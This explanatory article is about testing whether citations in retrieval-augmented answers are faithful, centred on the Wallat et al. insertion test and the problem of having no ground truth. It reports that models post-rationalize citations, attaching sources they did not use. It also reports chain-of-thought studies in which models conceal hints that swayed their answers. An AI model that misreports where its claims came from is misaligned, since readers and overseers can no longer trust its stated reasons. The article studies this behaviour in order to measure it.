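# Testing whether citations in retrieval-augmented answers are faithful when the true source is unknown

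## What a citation in a retrieval-augmented answer claims

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages for each question, and a language model receives them with the question before writing its answer. In many systems, the model also marks its statements with numbers that point to the passages. Much of the appeal is that readers can check the cited passages, which makes it easier to catch the plausible facts that language models sometimes make up.

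A model can often answer a question without any retrieved passage, because training lets it state many facts from its weights alone (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers call this stored knowledge parametric memory. When a correct statement has a citation, the model may have taken the statement from the cited passage, or it may have produced the statement from memory and then attached a passage that happened to fit. Tests of citation faithfulness try to distinguish these cases when the true source is unknown.

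### From a question to a cited answer

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) describe a fairly typical pipeline in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They split Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and put the page's title at the start of each chunk. For each of 1,444 questions from real users, BM25, a formula that scores chunks by the words they share with the question, retrieved 30 candidates. A neural ranker, ColBERT v2, then reordered them. Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, received the question and the top five chunks. It predicted which of the five were relevant and which it should cite, then wrote an answer without citations and another with them.

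The answers were short: 2.4 sentences on average, with about five citations. The stretch of text that carried a citation had a median length of four tokens, which is roughly a name or a title. The model's own citation plan turned out to be a poor guide to the citations it printed. By the paper's counts, 820 of 1,430 answers cited every document that the model had earlier marked for citation, 522 cited fewer, 12 cited a document it had not marked, and 76 cited nothing because the model declined to answer. (The paper's prose puts the first group at 46%, which does not match those counts.)

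Command-R+ generates citations as it writes its answer. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, call this generative citation and distinguish it from two other designs. In an attribution-first system, the model selects evidence for each part of the answer before it writes. In a post-hoc system, a retriever or another model looks for passages to attach to a finished answer. *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* (2025) describes the post-hoc task as taking a question and a generated answer and finding a document in the collection that supports the answer.

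That task doesn't depend on how the answer was produced. The search takes the finished text as input, and it would return the same document whether the model had read that document, a different one that agreed with it, or nothing at all. For this reason Wallat and colleagues call post-hoc citations unfaithful "by design". That seems right, though such a citation can still be true by luck. If the model answered without any passages, no citation can name the passage it used. If it did have passages, the search may happen to find the one it relied on, but the procedure would give no reason to believe that it had.

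Some designs are instead meant to record how an answer is built from its sources. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) has the model build text through explicit operations on source sentences, and the trace of those operations shows which sources were used. The same method can run on an existing answer, but then the trace shows one way to assemble the answer from the sources, not necessarily how it was produced.

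With generative and attribution-first citation, the answer may depend on the cited passage, but it doesn't have to. A model can select a passage, keep it in context, and still write what it would have written from memory.

### The definition of citation faithfulness

Wallat and colleagues give the definition that most of the later testing work needs. Take a set of documents that the system retrieved, and a statement in the answer that expresses some underlying claim. The citation of a document for that statement is faithful if

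1. the document belongs to the retrieved set,
2. the document supports the claim, and
3. the document causally affected the claim.

Earlier evaluation work concentrated on the second condition, which on its own is citation correctness. The third condition adds a new requirement, that the model used information from the document to produce the claim.

The distinction between a statement and its claim matters because the cited spans are so short. In one of the paper's examples, the model attaches a citation to the single word "tallest". The claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, and a document could contain "tallest" without supporting that claim. The preprint of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) applied the second and third conditions to the statement. The published version applies them to the claim, which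 is better.

In the paper's worked example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. The model answers that it is Berlin and cites documents 1 and 2. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife.

Suppose first that the model took the answer from document 1. The citation of document 1 is then faithful, because the system retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the claim came from it.

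Now suppose that the model produced "Berlin" from parametric memory and afterwards matched that answer to document 1. A reader who checks the citation will still find a passage that supports the claim, but the citation fails the third condition. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and here it produces a citation that is correct but unfaithful.

The citation of document 2 is more visibly wrong. The model again answered from memory, and it cited document 2 only because it contains the word "Berlin". The document does not say what the capital is, so the citation fails the second condition as well as the third, and any careful reader would catch the error.

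Readers cannot tell the first two cases apart from the answer alone, since both have the same words followed by the same citation number. The night-life citation is easy to detect and the least interesting to measure. How often citations are unfaithful in the hidden way has to be measured, and Wallat and colleagues' much-quoted estimate that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness depends heavily on how they tested for it.

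The paper also describes the reverse mismatch, in which a citation points to a document that the model used but that does not contain the statement. In its example, a passage saying that Bonn is no longer the capital might have prompted the answer "Berlin". Such a citation satisfies the third condition but fails the second, so it is not faithful by the definition, even though it correctly identifies a document that influenced the answer.

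The paper acknowledges that its definition is somewhat abstract. It states what must be true of a faithful citation, but not how to test for it. "Causally affected" is also vague when either the passage or the model's memory alone would have been enough to produce the same answer.

### Backing a statement and producing it

The second and third conditions correspond to two older ideas about what it means to attribute a text to a source. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named these corroborative attribution, which finds a source that supports the statement, and contributive attribution, which finds a source that helped produce it.

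Worledge and colleagues point out that corroborative sources do not depend on the model, since the same documents would support the same sentence if a different model had produced it. Contributive sources are specific to one model and one answer, and finding them means asking what would have happened without the source. Worledge and colleagues limited contributive sources to training data, so the comparison was with a model trained without the document. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to the passages given to the model, which is the version that matters for RAG. They ask which parts of the supplied text led the model to generate a given statement.

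Their example of how corroboration and contribution differ is a model that misreads a fact in a passage and writes something false. A search for corroboration may return nothing, because no passage supports the false statement, but a search for contribution should return the misread passage, and somebody can then correct the error.

The reader's purpose determines which of the two they need. Someone checking a single fact may need only corroboration. If passage 3 is trustworthy and says that the drug is safe in pregnancy, that reader has little reason to care whether the model got the fact from the passage or from its training data.

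Other purposes do require contributive sources. Worledge and colleagues give legal drafting as a case where people need both kinds. They need corroborative sources to confirm that the draft follows local law, and contributive sources to see which documents the draft borrows its concepts from, since small changes of wording matter there. A developer who wants to know why a system gave a wrong answer has to find the text that caused it. So does anyone looking for a document that an attacker planted to steer the model's answers, one of the uses Cohen-Wang and colleagues demonstrate.

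Knowing whether a model used a source also helps in judging how much evidence its answer adds. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) considers a user who suggests an answer to the model and gets the same answer back. The agreement is independent support for the user's idea if the model would have given that answer anyway, but it adds nothing if the model gave it only because the user did. Likewise, if the model merely copied a retrieved passage, someone who counts the passage and the answer as two sources has counted one source twice.

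This difference in purpose underlies a disagreement about when systems should cite a document. Buchmann and Gurevych hold that citations are for corroboration, and that a model should cite a relevant document even for information already in its parametric memory. Wallat and colleagues hold that a statement drawn from memory should have either no citation or an explicit label such as "model memory".

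The first policy is clearly better for a reader who only wants to verify a statement. Withholding a good reference because the model could have produced the statement without it makes the reader search again. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives an example from software documentation. A passage correctly states that a certain command works in version 1.x of the pandas library, but the model may have that fact in its weights. A method that scores passages by their influence may then give this one a low score, and a system that discards low-scoring passages would remove the evidence the reader needs. A citation with a note on where the statement came from would serve everybody, but the note can be accurate only if the system has some way to determine this.

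### The measuring instruments

Researchers mostly measure support with an entailment checker, also known as a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is a classifier that judges whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. Given the passage "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and the statement "Berlin is Germany's capital", it should output "supports"; given the night-life passage, it should output "neither". These checkers make mistakes, and Buchmann and Gurevych cite work in which the accuracy of automatic evaluators fell to about 50% on complex cases. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) call NLI verdicts a suboptimal proxy for citation quality.

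Even a perfectly accurate checker could not distinguish a faithful citation from a post-rationalized one, because it receives only the passage and the statement, with no information about the model that wrote the statement. In the Berlin example, its verdict on document 1 would be the same in both cases.

Measuring influence usually takes the model's own probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer as a whole has probability 0.36. For long answers the product becomes tiny, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

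log p(answer) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

where each term also depends on the question and the passages. This is the log-probability of the answer. Suppose that removing a passage lowers the answer's probability from 0.36 to 0.09. The answer has become four times less likely, and its log-probability has dropped by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use drops of this kind to judge how much a passage mattered. In one of their analyses a source counts as relevant if removing it changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least two.

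Probabilities and similar signals yield a score, which must be evaluated on cases where the answer is known. The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if a detector of post-rationalization scores two post-rationalized citations at 0.9 and 0.4, and two faithful ones at 0.6 and 0.2, it orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Because AUROC measures only ordering, it doesn't show where to set the threshold between the two kinds of citation or how common each kind is.

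### Competing uses of "faithfulness"

"Faithfulness" has no settled meaning in this literature, and a paper's title is a poor guide to what its authors measured. Many authors use the word to mean support alone. Wallat and colleagues also quote a looser usage, in which it covers only whether the selected documents influence the model as it writes.

*CiteCheck* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a Chinese dataset for "citation faithfulness detection". Annotators judged whether the cited documents together fully supported a statement. About 9% of the RAG system's original outputs failed, some because a document contradicted the statement and others because no cited document mentioned the point. The dataset is useful for testing checkers. On its test set, GPT-4o correctly classified 96.2% of the supported statements but only 71.6% of the unsupported ones. However, a post-rationalized citation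 counts as a positive example if the cited passage agrees with the answer.

*VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) likewise uses "citation faithfulness" to mean support. (*VeriCite* (2025) is a different work, a framework that checks a RAG system's statements against their passages to improve its citations.) Ma and colleagues had four language models answer 500 biomedical questions from PubMed abstracts, then ran an NLI model on each citation at the sentence level. With three or five abstracts retrieved per question, only 27–41% of citation pairs passed.

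That is a bad result for anyone who relies on such citations to check medical claims. But the 27–41% range doesn't measure how often the models used their sources. A model may have attached a passing citation to a claim it already had in memory, or it may have used an abstract but misread it, so that the citation failed.

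## Why there is no answer key for where an answer came from

A researcher checking a test of citation faithfulness would want a collection of cited statements, each reliably labelled as coming from a retrieved passage, from the model's parametric memory, or from both. Nobody has such a collection for ordinary answers. Wallat and colleagues name the lack of ground truth as an obstacle to evaluating citations. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) treat a statement's provenance as a hidden variable that they can define only by interfering with the passages.

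Nobody can directly see where a statement in an answer came from. For many statements, the right label would also be unclear to someone who could see everything.

### The same output from different processes

The faithful and the post-rationalized citations in the Berlin example look identical, so an annotator who has only the answer and the passages cannot tell which is which. Wallat and colleagues conclude that an evaluation has to consider both the citation and how the model arrived at it.

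A model's own probabilities may reveal little about whether a claim came from the passages or from memory. Abbas and colleagues studied six open-weight models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They obtained provenance labels by replacing a value in the passages, such as a year, with a false one and checking which value the model then reported. They then tested whether two measures from the original, unedited run could predict those labels. These were the probability of the token that stated the value and the entropy at that token, which is how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. On five of the six models, neither measure did detectably better than guessing. The sixth model had only six claims from memory, too few to interpret.

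The likely reason is that once a supporting passage is in the prompt, the model is confident of the value wherever it gets it from. Comparing the probabilities with and without the passages worked better, with a mean AUROC of 0.79 for the best version. But this comparison mostly shows whether the model already knew the value, and a model can know a fact without using that knowledge. One of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B, could produce the value with no passages at all for 220 claims, and for 191 of those it followed the edited passage anyway. (Abbas and colleagues looked only at output probabilities, so the model's internal activity may still hold something better.)

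### When memory and passage agree

Counterfactual dependence is the usual way to make the definition's causal condition precise. An effect depends on a cause in this sense if it happens when the cause is present and would not have happened without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this account to the philosopher David Lewis and describes a well-known case that it handles badly.

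Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. By the counterfactual test, neither rock broke the bottle. Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined.

"Berlin" is overdetermined in the same way if document 1 and the model's memory were each enough to produce it. Removing the document would not have changed the answer, but that does not show that the document played no part.

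The problem is harder in a variant that philosophers call preemption. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle was. Suzy's rock alone broke the bottle, but without it, Billy's would have. Similarly, a model could have copied "Berlin" from the document when it would otherwise have recalled the answer from memory, in which case the citation is faithful. Or it could have recalled "Berlin" without using the document, in which case the citation is post-rationalized. The model would still answer "Berlin" without the document in both cases, so removing the document can't distinguish them.

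If both sources contributed to the answer at once, it is less clear whether the citation is faithful. Wallat and colleagues explain their causal condition as information flowing from the document to the claim. The citation is faithful on that reading but not on the strict counterfactual one.

A researcher can remove the retrieved passages and see what the model answers from memory, but has no comparably easy way to remove one fact from the model's weights and see what it answers from the passages alone.

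This matters because overdetermined answers seem to be common. In the Qwen2.5-7B data, Abbas and colleagues were able to sort 425 claims by whether the model could state the value without passages. The procedure required the passages to contain the value in every case. For 191 of the claims (45%), the model could state the value unaided but changed it to match an edited passage, so either source was evidently enough to settle the answer. These figures come from one model and cover only facts with a number in them. The proportion will differ elsewhere, but the two sources will often agree, because a good search engine returns true passages and much of what a model remembers about well-known subjects is also true.

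Mueller qualifies his argument, which is about components inside a network rather than passages. Preemption is documented among such components, since some take over when a researcher disables others. But as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model. Causes in a network usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. By analogy, removing document 1 might lower the probability of "Berlin" even though the word stays the same. But when memory already makes the answer nearly certain, the passage has little room to raise its probability, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of the passage's effect.

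### How much influence is enough

Influence measured in probabilities comes in degrees, and the definition of citation faithfulness sets no threshold. Every token in the prompt enters the model's computation, so almost any retrieved passage will slightly change the probability of the answer. If any change counted, nearly every document in the context would meet the causal condition. If the change had to be decisive, many citations of documents the model did use would fail, because the model could have answered from memory without them.

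Researchers can pick a cutoff in between, such as Cohen-Wang and colleagues' factor of two. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the idea of a faithful citation gives no reason to choose two over 1.5 or ten. Mueller observes that interpretability methods often start with continuous effects and apply an arbitrary threshold, which produces a yes-or-no list of causes with the same problems as before.

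A passage can also influence one aspect of a statement and not another. Lewis later revised his account so that a cause may affect how or when something happens, as well as whether it happens. Suppose somebody asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and the model learned the year 1937 in training but also retrieves a passage containing the phrase "opened to traffic in 1937". If the model writes "The bridge opened to traffic in 1937", it may have taken the wording from the passage and the year from training. The passage clearly affected the sentence, but whether it affected the claim depends on which part of the claim one cares about, and a reader who checks the citation presumably cares about the year. Abbas and colleagues similarly restrict their labels to the provenance of the disputed value, rather than of the whole claim.

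Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should stop treating the faithfulness of explanations in general as a yes-or-no property. An explanation only approximates what the model did, so it loses information, and a strict enough test will always find some input where the explanation doesn't match the model. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A graded measure seems right for citations, since an answer often comes mostly, but not entirely, from the cited passage. But calibrating a graded score still requires cases in which the degree of influence is known, and this approach doesn't supply them.

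### One cited word and the claim behind it

Models' citations also make it hard to say what a label should attach to. Command-R+ cited about three of the five retrieved documents on average for each four-token span, and it cited one, two, three, four or all five with almost equal frequency.

One of its answers shows how this affects evaluation. A user asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model replied that in the novel *The Choice* she is in a coma for three months. It attached two documents to the word "novel", three to the title, and none to "three months", the information the user had asked for.

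To label the citations on the title, an evaluator first has to decide what claim the title expresses. The claim might be that *The Choice* is a novel, or that Gabby is a character in it, and a document could support one but not the other. Asking what caused the model to write the title is even odder, because the title was already in the user's question. The model could have copied it from there without using either a passage or its memory. Abbas and colleagues had the same problem with their values, and discarded every case in which the value appeared in the question because they could not decide where it came from.

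When a model cites several documents for one statement, an evaluator must also decide whether to label each pair of statement and document or the whole group of citations at once. If three cited documents all contain the fact, any one can be removed and the other two still support the statement. If each contains only part of the fact, the model may have needed all three. The two labeling methods treat these cases very differently. If the model cites all five retrieved documents for one word, the citation doesn't narrow down the source at all.

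The unit of text being scored can affect results as much as the method does. Abbas and colleagues measured how the passages changed the model's probabilities, first over the whole sentence and then at the single token that carried the disputed value. Averaging over the roughly dozen tokens in a sentence diluted the signal. Mean AUROC was 0.67 for the sentence and 0.79 for the token, although the improvement was statistically significant on only three of the six models. Without labels, a researcher who saw only the sentence-level scores could easily have attributed the weak signal to the model rather than to the averaging.

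### What human labels measure

In much of machine learning, the remedy for missing labels is to pay people to write them. Jacovi and Goldberg explain why that fails here. They separate the plausibility of an explanation, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. People can judge plausibility. They cannot judge faithfulness, since anybody who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. (Even where Abbas and colleagues had edited the passages to expose the source, pairs of annotators agreed on only 75–81% of items.)

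Labels that record the right evidence for a question don't help either, because they reflect what a person thinks the model should have relied on. For the Berlin question, an annotator would correctly mark document 1 as the evidence, whatever the model had used.

Explanations can help people without being faithful, so measuring their usefulness does not remove the need for judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct outputs, yet the highlights would have no connection with how the model decided. Citations could be useful in the same way. If correct answers tend to get better-matching passages, readers will catch more errors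 with citations than without, even if the model post-rationalized every citation.

People can label whether a source supports a claim, and most human-labelled citation datasets record this. In June 2026, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein used such labels to audit eight automatic scorers in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* The simplest scorers measured shared words or general similarity of meaning. BERTScore is more elaborate and matches the words of two texts by comparing the vectors a language model assigns to them. The rest were entailment checkers, including MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents.

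The main part of the audit used 1,610 items from four datasets. For each item, people had judged whether the cited evidence supported a sentence from a generated answer. (Another part of the audit is called "provenance", but it tests whether a scorer ranks a relevant passage first, which doesn't show what the model used.) Ding and colleagues counted a scorer as transferring if, on every dataset, it stayed within the 95% confidence interval of that dataset's best scorer.

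None of the eight did. The table gives the AUROC of three of them. The last column is for HAGRID, a separate dataset of long answers.

| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID (long answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

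The NLI model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but close to guessing on LFQA, where BERTScore was best. The same NLI model was also the best on HAGRID, so long answers can't fully explain its poor result on LFQA. A second NLI model with different training reached 0.72 on LFQA, so the problem isn't entailment checking in general. Long evidence may be part of the cause, since the LFQA passages averaged 321 words against 103 for AttributedQA, but Ding and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause.

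Picking a scorer by its past record did not work well either. When the scorer with the best average on three of the datasets was applied to the fourth, it fell short of the best scorer for that dataset by 0.172 AUROC, averaged over each dataset's turn as the fourth. Using MiniCheck on every dataset fell short by only 0.044.

All of this concerns support, the easier of the two properties. Ding and colleagues could see that the NLI model had failed on LFQA only because people had labelled that dataset. A method that estimates how much a passage influenced an answer might fail just as badly on a new dataset, and there would be no human labels to reveal the failure.

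### Agreement between methods

Without labels, agreement between two methods doesn't establish that both are right, because they can share mistakes. In the audit, Ding and colleagues had two language models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, judge support for 160 items. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between the models and the human labels. On the Stanford-GenSearch items, the models agreed even more closely, at 0.90, but still diverged from the human labels, so they evidently shared some mistakes.

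In a smaller but more extreme example from the same paper, one of the scores agreed with a measure of groundedness on all ten pairs of answers. But that measure was word overlap, which was also part of the score. Ding and colleagues call the check circular and do not rely on it.

Methods for estimating influence carry the same risk. When Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the same claims, performance depended mainly on the quantity each one computed. Two methods compared the model's probabilities at the disputed token with and without the passages. Their mean AUROCs were 0.788 and 0.789, a statistically undetectable difference. Methods that scored whole passages by removing or isolating them averaged between 0.59 and 0.67. A researcher who validated one passage-removal score against another might find reassuring agreement even though neither distinguishes the two kinds of claim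 very well.

That last judgement also has a weakness, because its labels came from another method, replacing values in the passages. A low AUROC for passage removal shows that removing a passage and editing it measure different things, but not which method correctly identifies provenance in the original, unedited run. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that none of the ten methods was designed to identify provenance, and they interpret the comparison as a test of whether contributing to a claim is the same as being its origin.

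*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations of language models, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Two proxies may agree because they share an assumption, and when they disagree, researchers have no way to tell which one failed.

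### Conditions that a faithful citation must meet

The usual way out is to ask for less. Instead of a test that recognises faithful citations, researchers look for conditions that every faithful citation must satisfy and check for violations. Wallat and colleagues propose two:

1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either give a different statement or change the process behind it, for example by relying on another document or on memory.
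2. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

Testing a condition that every faithful citation satisfies can show that a citation is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful, because unfaithful citations may satisfy the condition too. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that one suitable counterexample is enough to disprove the faithfulness of explanations, but that proving it would require a very large number of cases, perhaps every possible input.

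A system can satisfy the second condition on every question without producing a single faithful citation. Suppose a model always answers from memory, and a flawless entailment checker then attaches whichever retrieved passages support the answer. Adding irrelevant documents would never change the citations, because the checker would reject those documents. Satisfying the first condition doesn't prove faithfulness either. A model may rely on memory when the passage agrees with it and use the passage only when someone inserts a conflicting value, so a changed answer doesn't establish that the model was using the passage before the edit.

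Failing a test counts against a citation only if faithful citations really do satisfy the condition being tested and the test actually measures that condition. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) reports raw failure rates of 79–90% on one version of a planted-words test, but these turned out to reflect only how the researchers had sampled the passages. Each condition therefore needs checking on both points, which is hardest when the answer is overdetermined.

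The first condition survives this, but it is hard to test. Suppose the model took "Berlin" from document 1 but also has it in memory, and someone edits the document to say "Bonn". The model may reject the edited text and answer "Berlin" again from memory. The condition still allows the original citation to count as faithful, because the model's process changed even though its answer didn't. But a researcher who sees only the output can't distinguish this model from one that ignored document 1 all along. Wallat and colleagues left the condition untested because they judged that current techniques couldn't show the decision process in enough detail.

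A researcher can drop the clause about the process and require only that the answer change when the passage is edited. That condition is easy to test, but a faithful citation can fail it. Abbas and colleagues, who use this kind of test, concede that a model might use a passage and still give the same answer after the passage is edited, and that they would label such a claim as coming from memory.

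The second condition requires the answer to stay the same, which is meant to ensure that the model is still doing what it did before. But when several sources are each enough for "Berlin", an added document could make the model rely on document 3 instead of document 1 without changing the answer. A faithful system should then change its citation, and the condition would count that against it. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes irrelevant additions leave the basis of the answer unchanged, and they say that confirming this would require looking at the model's internal states.

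A narrower version of the second condition, that the model should not cite the irrelevant document itself, avoids the problem. A document that doesn't support the claim can't be a faithful citation for it, however many other sources were sufficient for "Berlin". If the model cites the irrelevant document, that citation is therefore definitely unfaithful. This is weaker evidence against the citations the model gave before the document was added, because they pointed to documents that may well have supported the claim. To count the violation against those citations too, a researcher has to argue that the model chose them in the same way.

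## The insertion test: planting the answer's words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested their condition about irrelevant documents with an experiment that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. They copied a few words from the model's answer into a document the model had not cited for those words, then asked the same question again. If the model now cited that document for the copied words, they took this as a sign that it had matched words instead of identifying the source it had used.

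This appears to be the first attempt to measure post-rationalization in citations, and Abbas and colleagues credit it with bringing the question to citations. The evidence comes from one model, released in 2024. In their December 2024 preprint, Wallat and colleagues called the test "preliminary" and their empirical analysis limited. The published version repeats the insertion results and adds a check on the planted documents and a comparison between the documents the model selected and those it cited.

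### The procedure

Wallat and colleagues took the questions from the Natural Questions dataset and used the pipeline described earlier, which gives Command-R+ five retrieved chunks per question. They ran the model in 4-bit form to fit it on a single GPU. This form stores each weight at reduced precision, which can slightly change a model's output.

Command-R+ doesn't place its citations until it has a complete draft. According to Cohere's *Model Card for C4AI Command R+*, the model adds citation markers only in the last of the default prompt's four steps. By then, it has its own finished wording in front of it and could simply look for documents that contain the same words. The insertion test checks for this kind of matching. (Cohere also offers a "fast" mode that writes the cited answer directly, at some cost in accuracy. The results below are for the four-step version.)

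One of the paper's examples starts from the question of who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.

1. The model answers from five documents, numbered 0 to 4. It names Carl Weathers and cites documents 1 and 2 for the name.
2. The researchers append the cited words, "Carl Weathers", to another document. Here they use a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, which now breaks off with the actor's name.
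3. They add the altered passage to the context as document 5 and have the model answer again.
4. They look for the original words in the new answer, and discard the case if the words are missing.
5. If the words are there, they check whether the model now cites the altered document for them.

The model named Carl Weathers again, and this time it cited documents 1, 2 and 5. The Nixon passage contains the name but nothing about *Rocky* or Apollo Creed, so it can't support the claim.

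The test works only if the planted text is too short to state the claim. If the researchers had inserted "Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films", the Nixon passage would have contained the answer, and citing it would have been correct. Command-R+ suits the test because the spans it cites are short.

Step 4 is there because a changed answer may have a different basis, and there is no earlier citation of the same words to compare with the new one. But Wallat and colleagues don't give their rule for matching old words to new ones, or say whether the model's output was deterministic. The sample code in Cohere's model card chooses tokens partly at random. If they did too, some answers would have changed even without any planted words.

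### The origin in tests of chain-of-thought explanations

Wallat and colleagues treat the citations a model generates with its answer as a form of self-explanation. They modelled their test on earlier work about another form, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted biasing features in prompts to see whether the written reasoning would mention them. As *Thought Branches* (2025) summarizes the finding, a hint can shift a model's answers to multiple-choice questions even when the reasoning never mentions it.

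Later researchers have varied the hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds, all of which push the model towards a wrong answer. One is the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and another reorders the options so that the target is always (A). *Unspoken Hints* (2025) compares problems with no hint, a correct hint and an incorrect hint, and counts a response as unfaithful if the model adopts the hint without acknowledging it.

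The insertion test catches a source that the explanation names but the model supposedly didn't use, whereas a hint test catches an influence that the explanation leaves out. Researchers who plant a hint can show that it had an effect by comparing answers with and without it. Wallat and colleagues require the statement to stay the same, so comparing answers can't show what the planted document did. They instead infer that the document wasn't the source because it contains the answer's words but not its claim.

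On the other hand, a positive result is harder to excuse than a chain of thought that omits a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a chain of thought can still be faithful. In one of its examples, the hinted model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay unobstructed. The hint changed the written reasoning, so one could call that reasoning incomplete rather than false. A citation of the Nixon passage is false, because the passage does not contain the fact it is cited for.

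### Three kinds of target document

Wallat and colleagues planted words in three kinds of document:

- **Random documents**, which BM25 had retrieved for unrelated questions. The altered document joined the original five in the context.
- **Relevant but uncited documents**, which the model had listed as relevant in its first step but had never cited. The altered version replaced the original.
- **Documents cited for something else**, which the model had cited in the same answer but for a different statement. Here too, the altered version replaced the original.

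The percentages in the last column are shares of the cases in which the statement reappeared.

| Target document | Cases | Statement reappeared | Model cited the planted document for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 (70%) | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 (68%) | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 (63%) | 290 (55%) |

Matching words can't fully explain the citations, because the model did not cite seven out of eight random documents that contained the planted words. It was far more likely to cite a document that it had already identified as relevant or cited elsewhere. Command-R+ plausibly selects a document that is on the right topic and contains the right words, without reliably checking whether the document makes the claim.

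However, the comparison is uneven, because the random document was added as a sixth at the end of the list, while the others replaced documents already among the five. In ordinary answers, Command-R+ cited the first document more than twice as often as the fifth. That could be because the reranker puts better documents first, but if the model is also more likely to cite a document because it appears early, the random documents were at a disadvantage.

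The conditions also differ in how sure we can be that the new citation is wrong. The Nixon passage clearly doesn't say who played Apollo Creed, but a document that the model judged relevant might well say so, because it could be about the *Rocky* films. The model might have left it uncited the first time because documents 1 and 2 were enough. If so, citing it in the second answer would be correct and might even be faithful. The 12% is therefore stronger evidence of unfaithful citation than the 57%, which became the headline figure.

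### Whether the planted documents contained the answer

Wallat and colleagues tried to check for this problem. They took the 679 cases in which the model had cited a planted document and asked each question again with fewer documents. The model received all the documents it had cited for the statement, one of those documents chosen at random, or the planted document alone. If the planted documents lacked the claim, the model should almost never have reproduced the statement from them.

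When given a planted document, the model reproduced the statement in 115 of the 679 cases (17%), and the rate ranged from 14% to 21% across the three kinds of document. When given all the originally cited documents, it reproduced the statement in 261 cases (38%), and when given one of them, in 228 (34%). Wallat and colleagues had expected a rate near zero for the planted documents and a higher one for the cited documents. They concluded from the gap that most of the planted documents didn't contain the claim.

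That conclusion is probably right, but the check only weakly supports it. The model failed to reproduce the statement 62% of the time even when given the documents it had originally cited, and many of those documents presumably contained the claim. A model's failure to reproduce a statement is therefore poor evidence that the document lacks it. Wallat and colleagues suggest that instability in language generation could explain some of these failures, and that some of the original citations may also have been unfaithful.

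The successes are ambiguous as well. Given the question and the Nixon passage, a model could write "Carl Weathers" because it already knew who played the part. The name at the end of the passage could also have worked as a hint, like the planted hints in chain-of-thought tests. Wallat and colleagues consider both explanations, along with the possibility that a few planted documents did contain the claim. Asking the questions without documents would have shown how many the model could answer from memory, but this wasn't one of their three setups. Reading the planted documents would be a more direct way to check whether they contained the claims. Wallat and colleagues report only a preliminary look, which suggested that they didn't.

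### What "up to 57%" counts

The published paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, while its conclusion says that up to 57% of "such insertions" result in post-rationalization. The conclusion is closer to what the experiment measured, but it omits the discarded cases. The researchers altered a relevant but uncited document, and in the 476 cases where the original statement reappeared, Command-R+ cited the altered document 273 times (57%).

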